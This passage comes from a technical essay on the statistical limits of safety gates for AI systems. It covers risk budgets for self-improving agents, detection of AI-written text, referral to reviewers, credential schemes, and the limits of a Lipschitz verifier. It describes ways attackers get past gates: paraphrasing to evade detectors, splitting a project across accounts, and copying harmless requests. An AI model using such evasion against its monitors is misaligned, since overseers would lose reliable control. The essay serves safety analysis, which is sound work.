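| Separation | Ceiling on total TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 15.1 |
| 1.5 | 42.0 |
| 2.0 | 95.0 |

At a separation of 2, the best classifier was almost exactly on the frontier. Over 500 steps, its total TPR is 432, above the ceiling of 95, because its total δ is 92.5 instead of 1. Scrivens lists the Neyman–Pearson test among the classifiers that fail, but that test would reach the ceiling if its threshold were set for a δ of 0.2% per step.

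A real test of the ceiling would set each classifier's threshold to B/N and measure the TPR that remains. This takes a lot of data. By the binomial formula, showing with 95% confidence that δ is at most B/N requires about 3N/B unsafe calibration examples. For 500 decisions and a budget of 1, that is 1,500 examples, and for a million decisions it is 3 million. On the schedule 1/n², the gate would need 3 million by step 1,000. For many owners this shortage will probably bind before the ceiling does. (Scrivens gives a requirement that grows as n^(2p) for training such a gate, but he derives it from an error bound that shows only how many examples are enough.)

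### What the budget should count

The sum of δₙ equals the expected number of unsafe acceptances only if every proposal is unsafe. In general that number is

$$\sum_n \pi_n\,\delta_n,$$

where πₙ is the chance that the nth proposal is unsafe. In Scrivens's robot experiments about 81% of the random changes were unsafe, so the two sums are close. A system that proposes changes with some care might have a far lower base rate.

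Suppose that 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and the owner will tolerate one expected unsafe acceptance in a million decisions. The rates δₙ can then add up to 1,000, which allows a δ of 0.1% at each step. For bell curves with a separation of 1, the ceiling on total TPR rises from 87 to about 18,300. This is still under 2% of the proposals, but it is high enough to allow a system the few thousand updates it needs.

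Over an endless run, a low base rate π doesn't remove the problem if it stays constant, because the sum of πδₙ is finite only when the sum of δₙ is. The base rate would have to fall. If πₙ were at most 1/n², for example, a gate that accepted everything would let through at most about 1.6 unsafe changes on average. But it would be hard to show that the base rate falls, especially since each accepted change can alter the system that makes the next proposal, so one unsafe change could raise the base rate for all later proposals.

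For irreversible harm, a budget of 1 is also too large. If every proposal is unsafe and the budget is spread thinly over many independent decisions, the chance of at least one unsafe acceptance is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Keeping that chance to about 5% requires a budget of about 0.05. With a separation of 1, the ceiling on safe acceptances over a million decisions then drops from 87 to about 8.

The condition on TPR is also open to question, because it counts safe changes whether or not they are useful. It also requires infinitely many, though an owner might be happy with fifty good ones. Scrivens answers that any finite target is arbitrary, because the run can always continue past it, and he refers readers who reject the infinite framing to the finite ceiling. The finite ceiling seems the more useful result. For instance, with a separation of 1 and a budget of 1, accepting 50 safe changes takes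 about 66,000 proposals, even if nearly all of them are safe.

### Limiting the chance of any false acceptance

Several research groups have built gates for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or code while the underlying language model stays fixed. The gate runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks, then accepts or rejects the change. A false acceptance here means adopting a change that doesn't improve the score. The result is lost performance rather than a hazard, but the budgeting problem has the same form.

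The strictest approach comes from Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their method, SGM, limits the chance that the agent ever adopts a non-improving change. Each test k gets an allowance αₖ, the highest chance of a false acceptance it may have, and the allowances add up to at most B. The chance of any false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most B. One valid choice is

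$$\alpha_k = \frac{B}{k(k+1)},$$

which needs no advance knowledge of the number of tests. It is also close to a power-law schedule with p = 2, so the gate's ability to recognise good changes falls quickly.

Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens in an example where each observation is +1 or −1 and the proposed change has a true average of 0.10. The gate may collect up to 512 observations, and the risk budget is 5%.

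| Test | Allowance | Chance that SGM accepts the change | Chance for the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The last column is the Neyman–Pearson frontier for this problem, which is almost the same as the frontier for bell curves with a separation of 2.26. SGM's test accepts the change much less often than the frontier allows, so a better test would help. But no test with 512 observations could accept this change often by the 40th attempt.

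This gate can increase separation by running more tasks, unlike a gate with a fixed list of features. To keep a 50% chance of accepting the change, the best test needs about 1,600 observations at the 40th attempt and about 5,500 at the millionth. The number grows only with the logarithm of the attempt number, so a gate whose evidence grows this way can meet both of Scrivens's conditions, as long as the available improvements don't shrink. The practical limit is then the resources needed to gather evidence. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement can go.

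Wu and colleagues also prove a version of the M·B limit. If the likelihood ratio of each test's evidence never exceeds C, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most C·B. But with 512 observations of this kind, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the bound is too loose to predict when a real agent would stop improving.

Strict control did more harm than good in their simulations. Over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings, SGM made a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3% to 4% for a simpler gate that allowed a 5% risk of error on every test. But nearly all the false acceptances SGM avoided were of changes with no effect, and it ended with a lower score in every setting. When the best available changes were improvements of 0.10, SGM accepted an average of 0.32 good changes per run, while the simpler gate accepted 1.30. Wu and colleagues note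 that Feng, Emerson and Simon described the same loss of power in 2021 for updates to medical software.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a fixed error budget into a larger system that also has search and self-repair. The system raised the number of solved software tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These gains come from all the mechanisms together, so they don't show how much the budget alone helped or hurt.

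### Limiting each decision separately

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives every proposed change the same allowance for false acceptances, usually 5%, and doesn't limit the total. For each change, the gate starts with a wealth of 1 and looks only at tasks where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. On each of these tasks, it bets half its wealth that the new version succeeded, so its wealth rises by half if it is right and falls by half if it is wrong. It adopts the change if its wealth reaches 20, which eight wins in a row are enough to achieve. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

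Over 100 useless proposals, such a gate could make five false acceptances on average. This is the fixed-δ gate that violates Scrivens's first condition. ZayxShawn states explicitly that the guarantee covers only single decisions. The gate also treats each change's test results as a fresh stream, although the agent reuses the same small set of tasks and earlier results influence later proposals.

The baseline was a "greedy" gate, which adopts any change that raises the measured score. In runs where one proposal was a known large improvement, greedy gates adopted about three changes each, and 30% to 42% of those didn't help. PACE adopted only the real improvement, but five runs per model with one acceptance each are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. In runs with no large improvement available, greedy gates adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged less than one.

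ZayxShawn argues against correcting for the number of tests, partly because that number is unknown in an open-ended run, but SGM's schedule shows that the correction doesn't require it. The other objection is stronger, because a gate that did correct across rounds missed the known improvement entirely when its error level was 1%.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of the agent's adopted updates that are bad, which they call the false evolution rate. An update counts as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance.

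The TRUST method starts with a budget q, which limits the expected share of bad updates among those the agent adopts. A test with allowance α uses α/(R + 1) of the budget, where R is the number of updates adopted so far. If the agent adopts a bad update at this point, it will have adopted at least R + 1 updates by the end, so this one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share. A bad update passes with probability at most α, so the expected addition is at most α/(R + 1), the amount the test used. These amounts never total more than q, so the expected share is also at most q.

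Each adopted update lets later tests have a larger allowance for the same share of the risk budget, whereas SGM's allowances only shrink. With a budget of 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first test gets an allowance of 1%, but after nine adoptions a test can have 10% without using more of the budget.

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks with two language models, using 30 rounds and five runs in each of the six settings. These are the averages over the settings, where a bad update is any that failed to improve the test score:

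| Gate | What it limits | Gain in score (points) | Bad share of adopted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | nothing | 23.6 | 45.59% |
| PACE | errors in each test | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | any error in the run | 2.8 | 0% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | any error in the run | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | share of bad updates | 24.8 | 2.78% |

The two SGM gates adopted a total of three updates across all their runs, partly because of the tests chosen for them. With 200 examples and an error allowance of 2.5%, Hoeffding's test requires a measured gain of more than 19 points. SGM also works with stronger tests, so the comparison overstates how many updates are lost by limiting errors over a whole run.

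TRUST's 2.78% seems to come from just two of its 30 runs, and PACE's 1.1% from one, so we can't tell from these data which makes fewer errors. TRUST had the higher gain in all six settings. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured figure, since it allows a bad share of 30% and ignores losses smaller than 10 points. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same examples, and Gao and colleagues can't determine the right size of that correction from data. In one setting, the bad share was 23% without the correction and zero with three times the standard amount.

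These errors are mild. Nearly half of the updates the greedy gate adopted were bad, yet its final gain was only about a point below TRUST's because later improvements made up for the losses. Later improvements can't undo the harm from a leaked pathogen protocol or a disabled safeguard.

A limit on the unsafe share of accepted changes is therefore the wrong guarantee for hazards. If a gate with bell-curve scores, a separation of 3 and a fixed δ of 1% screens a million proposals, half of them unsafe, it accepts 375,000 safe changes and 5,000 unsafe ones. The unsafe share is 1.3%, which would satisfy almost any such limit. As the gate keeps running, that share stays at 1.3% while the number of unsafe changes it has accepted keeps growing.

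## Raising the ceiling with more information or referral

Every ceiling so far applies to a gate whose observations are fixed. A stricter threshold or a better classifier changes where the gate operates relative to its frontier, but only new evidence about the items can raise the frontier.

### What counts as new evidence

Suppose an owner can give the gate either the full text of a request or a short summary of it. The summary is a garbling of the text, which means that one can produce it from the text alone, possibly by adding random noise. A gate with the text can write the summary itself and then do whatever a summary-based gate would do. The frontier for the text is therefore at least as high as that for the summary at every δ.

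Ray states this result for gates on AI agents and credits the statistician David Blackwell, who compared observations in this way in 1953. The result implies that adding a feature to what the gate receives never lowers the frontier, and that translating, summarising or re-scoring the old observation never raises it. Ensembles on the same observations can't exceed the frontier for the same reason. A trained classifier can still get worse when it receives an extra feature, because it has more to learn from the same examples.

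Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one observation's frontier is at least as high as another's at every δ, the second is statistically a garbling of the first. If the two frontiers cross, neither observation is a garbling of the other, and which one is better depends on the owner's δ.

Ray adds that finer information may not help at a particular δ. In the five-signal example, signal 3 covers 15% of safe items and 15% of unsafe ones. Suppose a new check splits it into a good part, with 14% of safe items and 1% of unsafe ones, and a bad part, with 1% of safe items and 14% of unsafe ones. At a 5% limit, the highest TPR rises from 70% to 76.5%. At a 1% limit, it stays at 40%, because accepting signal 1 already uses up the whole limit, and signal 1 has a likelihood ratio of 40, compared with only 14 for the good part. To help a strict gate, new evidence has to make some safe items look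 safer than the items the gate already accepts.

### Repeated looks

The most obvious new evidence is a second observation of the same kind, or "look". With one look at the five signals and a δ of 0.1%, the highest TPR is 4%. If the two looks are independent among safe items and among unsafe items, their likelihood ratios multiply. An item that shows signal 1 twice has a ratio of 1,600, and one that shows signals 1 and 2, in either order, has a ratio of 300. Together, these patterns cover 40% of safe items and only 0.09% of unsafe ones. Accepting some of the items that show signal 2 twice uses the rest of the allowance and raises TPR to 40.6%, about ten times the limit with one look.

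When scores follow bell curves, adding up n independent looks multiplies the distance between the means by n but the standard deviation by only √n, so the separation grows from Δ to Δ√n. Nine looks, each with a separation of 1, work as well as one look with a separation of 3.

Independence is a lot to ask, though. If any two looks at an item have a correlation of ρ within each population, the combined separation is

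$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}},$$

which never exceeds Δ/√ρ. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.1%, the highest TPR is:

| Looks | Independent | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 81.9% | 10.5% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 13.1% |
| no limit | 100% | 13.8% |

The looks are correlated because something about the item biases them all in the same direction. For example, a professional who tests networks by attacking them will resemble an intruder in almost every message. Reading more messages averages out chance differences in wording but doesn't remove the resemblance.

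After 100 correlated looks, one more look from an unrelated source, also with a separation of 1, raises TPR from 13% to 19%. Additional correlated looks, however many, could not raise it that far. An attacker can also prevent repeated looks by splitting a project into ordinary questions and sending them from separate accounts.

### How many looks, and when to stop

A result known as Stein's lemma gives the long-run value of independent looks. If we hold TPR at any level strictly between 0 and 100%, the lowest possible δ shrinks roughly as

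$$\delta \approx e^{-n\,\text{KL}(P^+\|P^-)}.$$

If we hold δ fixed instead, the share of safe items rejected shrinks at a rate given by KL(P⁻‖P⁺). For the five signals, the rate is 1.86 for δ and 1.36 for false rejections, so each extra look eventually divides δ by about 6.4 or, with δ fixed, divides false rejections by about 3.9. For bell curves, both rates are Δ²/2.

The lemma describes only the limit of many looks and is too optimistic for planning. With Δ = 1 and a TPR of 90%, its formula gives 28 looks for a δ of one in a million, but the exact number is 37. A δ of 0.1% takes 20 looks, so 17 more make false acceptances a thousand times rarer while TPR stays at 90%. With a single look, the same reduction in δ would lower TPR from 1.8% to 0.0087%.

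Not every item needs the same number. In the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the gate multiplies the likelihood ratios as the looks come in. It accepts the item once the product reaches about TPR/δ, rejects it once the product falls to about (1 − TPR)/(1 − δ), and otherwise takes another look. For a TPR of 90% and a δ of 0.1%, these bounds are 900 and 0.1. The average number of looks at a safe item is about

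$$\frac{\text{TPR}\,\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\delta} + (1-\text{TPR})\,\ln\frac{1-\text{TPR}}{1-\delta}}{\text{KL}(P^+\|P^-)}.$$

The numerator is the left-hand side of the earlier Kullback–Leibler bound. With Δ = 1, a safe item takes about 12 looks on average and an unsafe one about 5, compared with 20 for the fixed plan. The true averages are a little higher because the product usually jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer looks on average for either population.

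This suits a gate that can hold an item while it gathers evidence, such as one that runs more tests on a proposed model update, but not a chatbot whose user expects a reply in seconds. The test also multiplies ratios as though the looks were independent. If they aren't, it counts shared evidence again at every look and will accept some unsafe items with great confidence.

### The dispute over AI-written text

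In 2023, researchers debated whether anyone could reliably detect AI-written text, and disagreed about the value of additional observations. Such a detector is a gate that should accept human writing and reject AI writing, so human texts are the "safe" population.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection would become close to hopeless. Their theorem starts from the total variation bound, TPR ≤ δ + TV. Since TPR can't exceed 1 either, integrating over δ limits the area under the ROC curve:

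$$\text{area} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 10%, no detector's area under the ROC curve can exceed 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues expected this distance to shrink as language models improved, because developers train the models to imitate human text. As evidence, they defeated several detectors by repeatedly rewriting AI text with a paraphrasing model. Some of these detectors look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model's developer plants in its output. They also trained classifiers to estimate the distance for models in the GPT-2 family, and the estimates were smaller for larger models.

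That second piece of evidence is weak because such estimates are only lower bounds. They may have fallen because the larger models' text was harder for the classifiers to learn from.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the inequality but replied that its total variation distance (TV) depends on how much text the detector gets. Unless human and AI text have exactly the same distribution, the TV between n independent samples of each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the text required. In their experiments, detectors did better on longer passages.

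Bell curves show how much this can matter. A total variation of 10% corresponds to a separation of 0.25:

| Independent samples | Area under the curve | TPR at δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.23% |
| 100 | 0.962 | 28% |
| 400 | 0.9998 | 97% |

Both theorems are correct and compatible. The disagreement is about how much independent text a detector will have. Someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account may have hundreds of posts, while a teacher has one essay, whose sentences aren't independent samples. A student who writes like a chatbot probably does so in every paragraph, which is the correlation problem described earlier. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to some dependent samples, but dependence raises the amount of text required.

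Tests from 2025 suggest that detectors can work well, at least on text that nobody has disguised to evade them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages of various lengths and genres. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates near zero, even on most very short passages. Only Pangram could limit wrongly flagged human texts to 0.5% without missing much AI text. In a study of 300 articles by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), a majority vote of five people who often use language models for writing misjudged only one article. Most of the automatic detectors in that study did worse, so they must have been below the frontier, and their errors were not evidence that human and AI text had become hard to tell apart.

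Detectors catch much less AI text when an opponent is determined to evade them. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues had a language model rewrite AI text while a detector steered it towards wording that scored as human. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human texts, the share of AI texts caught fell by an average of 88% across a range of detectors. The attack also worked on detectors other than the one that steered it. This doesn't show that the rewritten text was close to human text in total variation, since a new detector might catch what these missed, but a detector's owner can't assume in advance that one will.

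### Leaving some cases undecided

A gate that can't gather more information on every item could still avoid deciding the doubtful ones. Rava and Gang (2026) study a rule with two thresholds in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*. Applied to a gate, the rule accepts an item if the likelihood ratio is above the upper threshold u, rejects it if the ratio is below the lower threshold ℓ, and leaves it undecided in between.

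They limit both errors, but count them only among decided cases. The selective false acceptance rate is

$$\frac{P^-(\text{accept})}{P^-(\text{accept}) + P^-(\text{reject})},$$

and the selective false rejection rate has the same form for safe items. The aim is to leave as few cases undecided as possible while keeping both rates within their limits.

Rava and Gang prove that if the two populations are known, some rule with two thresholds on the likelihood ratio is optimal (with randomisation for ties, as in the original lemma). They start with any rule that meets both limits. Keeping the shares of all items it accepts and rejects fixed, they move the acceptances to the items with the highest ratios and the rejections to those with the lowest. This cannot reduce the correct decisions or increase the wrong ones within either population, so neither selective error goes up, and the undecided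 share stays the same.

To test a version that learns from data, they used records of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida. The records include scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. The task was to predict whether a person would have a recorded new offence within two years. A standard Neyman–Pearson classifier that had to decide every case kept one error under 25%, but the other was well above it. With both selective errors limited to the same level, the rule with two thresholds left these shares undecided:

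| Limit on each error | Undecided cases |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

At the 20% limit, the rule made no decisions in 570 of 1,000 random splits of the data. The 25% limit still allowed up to a quarter of the decisions in each group to be wrong.

Cases go undecided partly because the populations overlap and partly because the procedure has to show from calibration data, with 95% confidence, that both limits hold. In a simulation with bell curves, a separation of 2 and limits of 10%, the ideal rule leaves 19.4% of cases undecided, while Rava and Gang's procedure left 42.2% undecided with 500 calibration examples from each population. Nobody knows the ideal rule for the COMPAS data, so we can't divide the 64% left undecided between the two causes.

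Abstaining doesn't raise the frontier, so any benefit has to come from what happens next to the items set aside. In the bell-curve simulation, the ideal rule accepts 72.5% of safe items and 8.1% of unsafe ones. An ordinary gate with a δ of 8.1% also has a TPR of 72.5%, because the upper threshold alone determines which items get through. The lower threshold only divides the remaining items into those the rule refuses and those it sets aside. The selective rate is 10% instead of 8.1% because its denominator leaves out the unsafe items that the rule set aside.

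### Referring the undecided cases

If the undecided cases go to a reviewer, the gate and the reviewer together form a larger gate. When the reviewer has only the same request to read, the same frontier limits this larger gate, so even a careful reviewer can at best bring it up to that frontier. To exceed the frontier, the reviewer needs information the gate lacked, such as the customer's signed permission for a security test.

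The earlier service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them unsafe. With a separation of 3 and a δ of 0.1%, its gate alone has a TPR of 46%. The gate could instead use a stricter threshold, with a δ of 0.05%, and send reviewers the requests that score between that threshold and the one with a δ of 1%. If the reviewers had independent evidence with a separation of 2, they could accept about 5% of the unsafe requests in this band, which would use up the other 0.05% of the limit. Total TPR would rise to 62%.

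But the band contains about 364,000 safe requests a day and fewer than 10 unsafe ones. Few services could review that many, and a reviewer who finds one unsafe request in 38,000 is unlikely to stay alert. Reviewer capacity also limits the benefit, because referral can raise TPR by at most the share of safe requests referred. If reviewers can handle 1% of requests, TPR can rise by only about one percentage point.

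Reviewers could also ask the requester for an explanation. An attacker can write one too, so the explanation adds little unless the reviewer can check it against something the attacker doesn't control.

### Evidence that an attacker can copy

A 2026 paper by Wu, Zhu, Zhang and Yu, *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, builds a theorem on this point. It makes two main assumptions. The first is that the task is dual-use, so the same answer can help an authorised professional or an attacker, and the model has to answer before anyone knows which of them is asking. The second is that the evidence is copyable, so an attacker can reproduce a harmless user's request and the whole conversation before it. Under these conditions, the paper derives the exact minimum amount of help that attackers get in the worst case if the model keeps giving useful answers.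 It concludes that useful capability, reliable safety and open access can't all coexist.

For a gate that only accepts or rejects, we can derive the simplest version directly. TPR is the average acceptance probability over safe requests, so at least one safe-looking request must have an acceptance probability of TPR or more. An attacker who copies that request gets through at least as often, which gives

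$$\delta_{\text{worst}} \ge \text{TPR}.$$

In the worst case, an attacker can copy every message a safe user would send, so the frontier is the diagonal, where the gate accepts safe requests and attackers' requests at the same rate. A gate that must accept fewer than 1% of attackers' requests can then accept fewer than 1% of safe ones, however many messages it reads.

The first assumption limits the theorem to cases where the harmless request and the harmful one need the same answer, as with finding the weak points in a piece of software. An attacker who copies a harmless question gets the answer to that question, and gains nothing if that answer is useless for causing harm.

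Wu, Zhu, Zhang and Yu propose adding a trusted credential that is hard to copy and predicts what the requester will actually do with the answer. Its value depends on how many attackers hold one. Suppose that 30% of safe requests come with a credential, and that the gate's scores are bell curves with a separation of 1, unrelated to who holds the credential. At a δ of 0.1%:

| Unsafe requests with the credential | Highest TPR |
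|---|---|
| no credential scheme | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% |

When one attacker in ten has a credential, the scheme achieves almost nothing. If only one in 1,000 has one, the gate can accept nearly every credential holder, and stricter checks beyond that point add little. The owner would then gain more by giving credentials to more legitimate users, because the gate still refuses nearly everyone without one.

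The paper also gives a stronger condition for removing the minimum altogether. For a gate, this again means that some safe requests must carry evidence that unsafe requests never carry. A credential doesn't meet this condition if attackers occasionally steal it or if one holder in a thousand misuses it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Both companies now run credential schemes for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Approved users get fewer refusals on certain models, and the more capable models generally require Red, which is open only to organisations. OpenAI assesses applications by considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

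OpenAI also requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key must hold a passkey that nobody can copy, sync or back up to another device, and a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. A stolen password is therefore not enough to take over a verified account.

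Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants supply details for an identity check, describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Individuals can get only Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each new organisation in depth with the US government. It also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

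A security key makes a credential hard to copy, but it gives no information about what its owner will do. The description of the work and the limits on use are meant to provide that. OpenAI allows work only on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and it forbids users from passing their access on to customers. Anthropic accepts applications from firms that want to do security work for clients, provided the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. These rules bind honest users, but an attacker with a real identity and a plausible job could agree to all of them.

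Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain data by default to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access later. It can therefore assess the same user repeatedly. Verification makes these assessments more useful, because a user who loses access can't easily return under a new name. The assessments are still correlated, for the reasons above, and they come after the model has already answered.

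OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. It also had to withdraw Blue access from some individual accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process, and it asked those users to apply again. In describing its programme, neither company estimates the share of misuse that comes from approved accounts, which determines which row of the table applies.

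## Whether proof-based checks escape the limit

An owner who can't get better evidence about a change might try to prove it safe. Scrivens argues that this escapes the limit altogether. In his account, a classifier that never accepts an unsafe change ends up accepting nothing, while a verifier can keep δ at zero forever and still accept safe changes. He concludes that gates for self-improving systems "should be built on verification, not classification".

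### The ball verifier

His main example is the small network from the earlier tests, whose 240 parameters steer a simulated robot around obstacles. Take a controller θ₀ and simulate it on a fixed list of journeys, the operating domain. If the robot never hits anything, let m be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle on any of these journeys. Then find a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how far the robot's path can shift when the parameters change:

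$$\text{largest shift in the path} \;\le\; L\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|.$$

Here ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the parameters. The verifier accepts the new controller θ if

$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| < \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then shifts by less than m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle that was at least m away. Every controller the gate accepts is therefore safe on the listed journeys, and δ is zero there. The accepted controllers fill a ball of radius m/L around θ₀. In the main experiment m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the radius was 0.0073. Checking a change took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

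The proof covers only the journeys on the list, which had 100 pairs of start and target. Even 100 safe journeys drawn at random would only establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of new journeys end in a collision. The evidence here is weaker, because Scrivens searched 5,000 random controllers for the one with the largest margin on the list.

### Why the lemma still covers a verifier

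A verifier accepts some items and rejects the rest, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to it as to any other gate. Let A be the set of controllers in the ball. The proof shows that P⁻(A) = 0, and the gate is useful only if P⁺(A) > 0. Both conditions can hold only if the safe and unsafe populations don't fully overlap in what the verifier observes.

Proof-based checks don't escape the limit, because the limit doesn't apply to the verifier. The impossibility theorem concerns gates whose observations overlap between safe and unsafe cases, such as a short list of measured features. The verifier observes all 240 parameters, which determine whether a controller is safe on the listed journeys. Scrivens compares a gate that has compressed information with one that has all of it, then attributes the difference to verification.

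Classifiers trained on the raw parameters had the same information as the verifier but failed to learn the rule that separates the populations. The verifier didn't have to learn the rule because its designer worked out part of it from how the controller behaves, and that part is enough to certify a small region. This gives the verifier an advantage over a classifier in finding and justifying a good gate, but it doesn't move the frontier.

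Full simulation also uses all the information. Scrivens tested gates modelled on methods from safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward under safety constraints. When two of these gates could run the complete safety test, they accepted safe changes and no unsafe ones. He sets them aside because they "effectively run the oracle". For this robot, though, simulating 500 changes takes under four minutes, so the owner has little need for a faster check.

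### Two sizes of change

In the headline comparison, the verifier accepted all 500 changes with no false acceptances, and all the classifiers failed. But Scrivens tested the verifier and the classifiers on different changes. Each change added a random number to every parameter, and the mutation scale is the standard deviation of those numbers.

| Mutation scale | Typical length of a change | Share of changes that are safe | Share the verifier accepts |
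|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, used for the classifiers | 0.155 | about 19% | practically none |
| 0.00033, used for the verifier | 0.005 | 100% | 100% |

Neither scale shows that the verifier can tell safe changes from unsafe ones. At the larger scale, a typical change is about 21 times as long as the ball's radius, so the verifier in effect rejects everything. At the smaller scale, all 500 changes were safe, so the run couldn't measure δ, and a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record.

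Small improvements can still accumulate through what Scrivens calls ball chaining, in which the system improves the controller inside one ball, runs the full safety test on the result, and draws a new ball around it. Ten rounds improved the steering robot's performance by about 10%. In the run he tabulates, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated arm, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61.

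He describes this as "unbounded" safe improvement, but ten rounds can't establish that. If the balls kept shrinking by a constant factor, the total distance would stay below a fixed limit however many rounds the system ran. The formal condition requires only that the gate accept infinitely many safe changes, and a verifier can easily meet it without improving anything by accepting tiny changes inside its first ball forever.

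### When L is only an estimate

The guarantee fails if L is too small, and most of these experiments used an estimated L. For the 500-change run, Scrivens perturbed the controller in 250 random directions and along 50 single parameters, then set L to 2.5 times the largest sensitivity he found.

Random sampling can miss the direction in which the path is most sensitive to changes. Suppose the path responds to changes in only one direction, which isn't aligned with any single parameter. In 240 dimensions, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to that one, so the largest of 250 measurements would be about a fifth of the true L. Multiplying it by 2.5 gives only about half the true L. An optimiser looking for better performance may well find the sensitive direction that random sampling missed.

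Scrivens also derives analytical bounds on L for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, and says that these make δ = 0 unconditional. The balls they certify are much smaller:

| Parameters | Radius from measured sensitivity | Radius from the analytical bound |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 17,408 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

With a radius of 0.0021, the verifier would have rejected almost all of the 500 changes it accepted in the main run. So the unconditional guarantee does not apply to the ball that produced the perfect acceptance record.

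One test did produce false acceptances. Scrivens put obstacles in the simulated arm's workspace and ran ball chaining with five random seeds. Four seeds produced no false acceptances and one produced 6 in 400 checks, though his reported average of 1.4 per seed implies 7. A correct proof allows no exceptions, so the estimated L or the measured margin must have been wrong in that run.

### The test on a language model

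Scrivens then applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. He fine-tuned it for 200 steps with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The ball check accepted 158 of the 200 steps (79%). At each of the other 42, the model passed a safety test of ten adversarial prompts.

A stricter test with 50 prompts went worse. The ball check accepted 75.5% of steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 full tests, and the final model also failed, with a score of 0.98. Either the ball check had let through a harmful change, or training had continued from a model that had already failed. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates as a sign that the mechanism works with any safety test. They are at least as plausibly a warning, because the ball check accepted about as many steps when the model was failing as when it was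 passing.

The margin also looks wrong. He sets m to 1.0, which appears to be the share of prompts that the model handles safely. But a model that scores 0.98 counts as unsafe under the 50-prompt test, so the margin is at most 0.02 and the ball should be at least 50 times smaller. Such a score also jumps when a single reply flips from safe to unsafe, so it has no finite L.

Scrivens concedes that L at this scale is an estimate and that computing a valid bound is the main open problem. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) suggests how hard that could be. It reports a 145-million-parameter language model whose provable bound was 10²⁶⁴ once it matched a standard model's accuracy. That bound covers sensitivity to inputs, while the ball verifier needs one for sensitivity to parameters, but a parameter bound anywhere near this size would leave no room for any change.

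### How Scrivens defends the distinction

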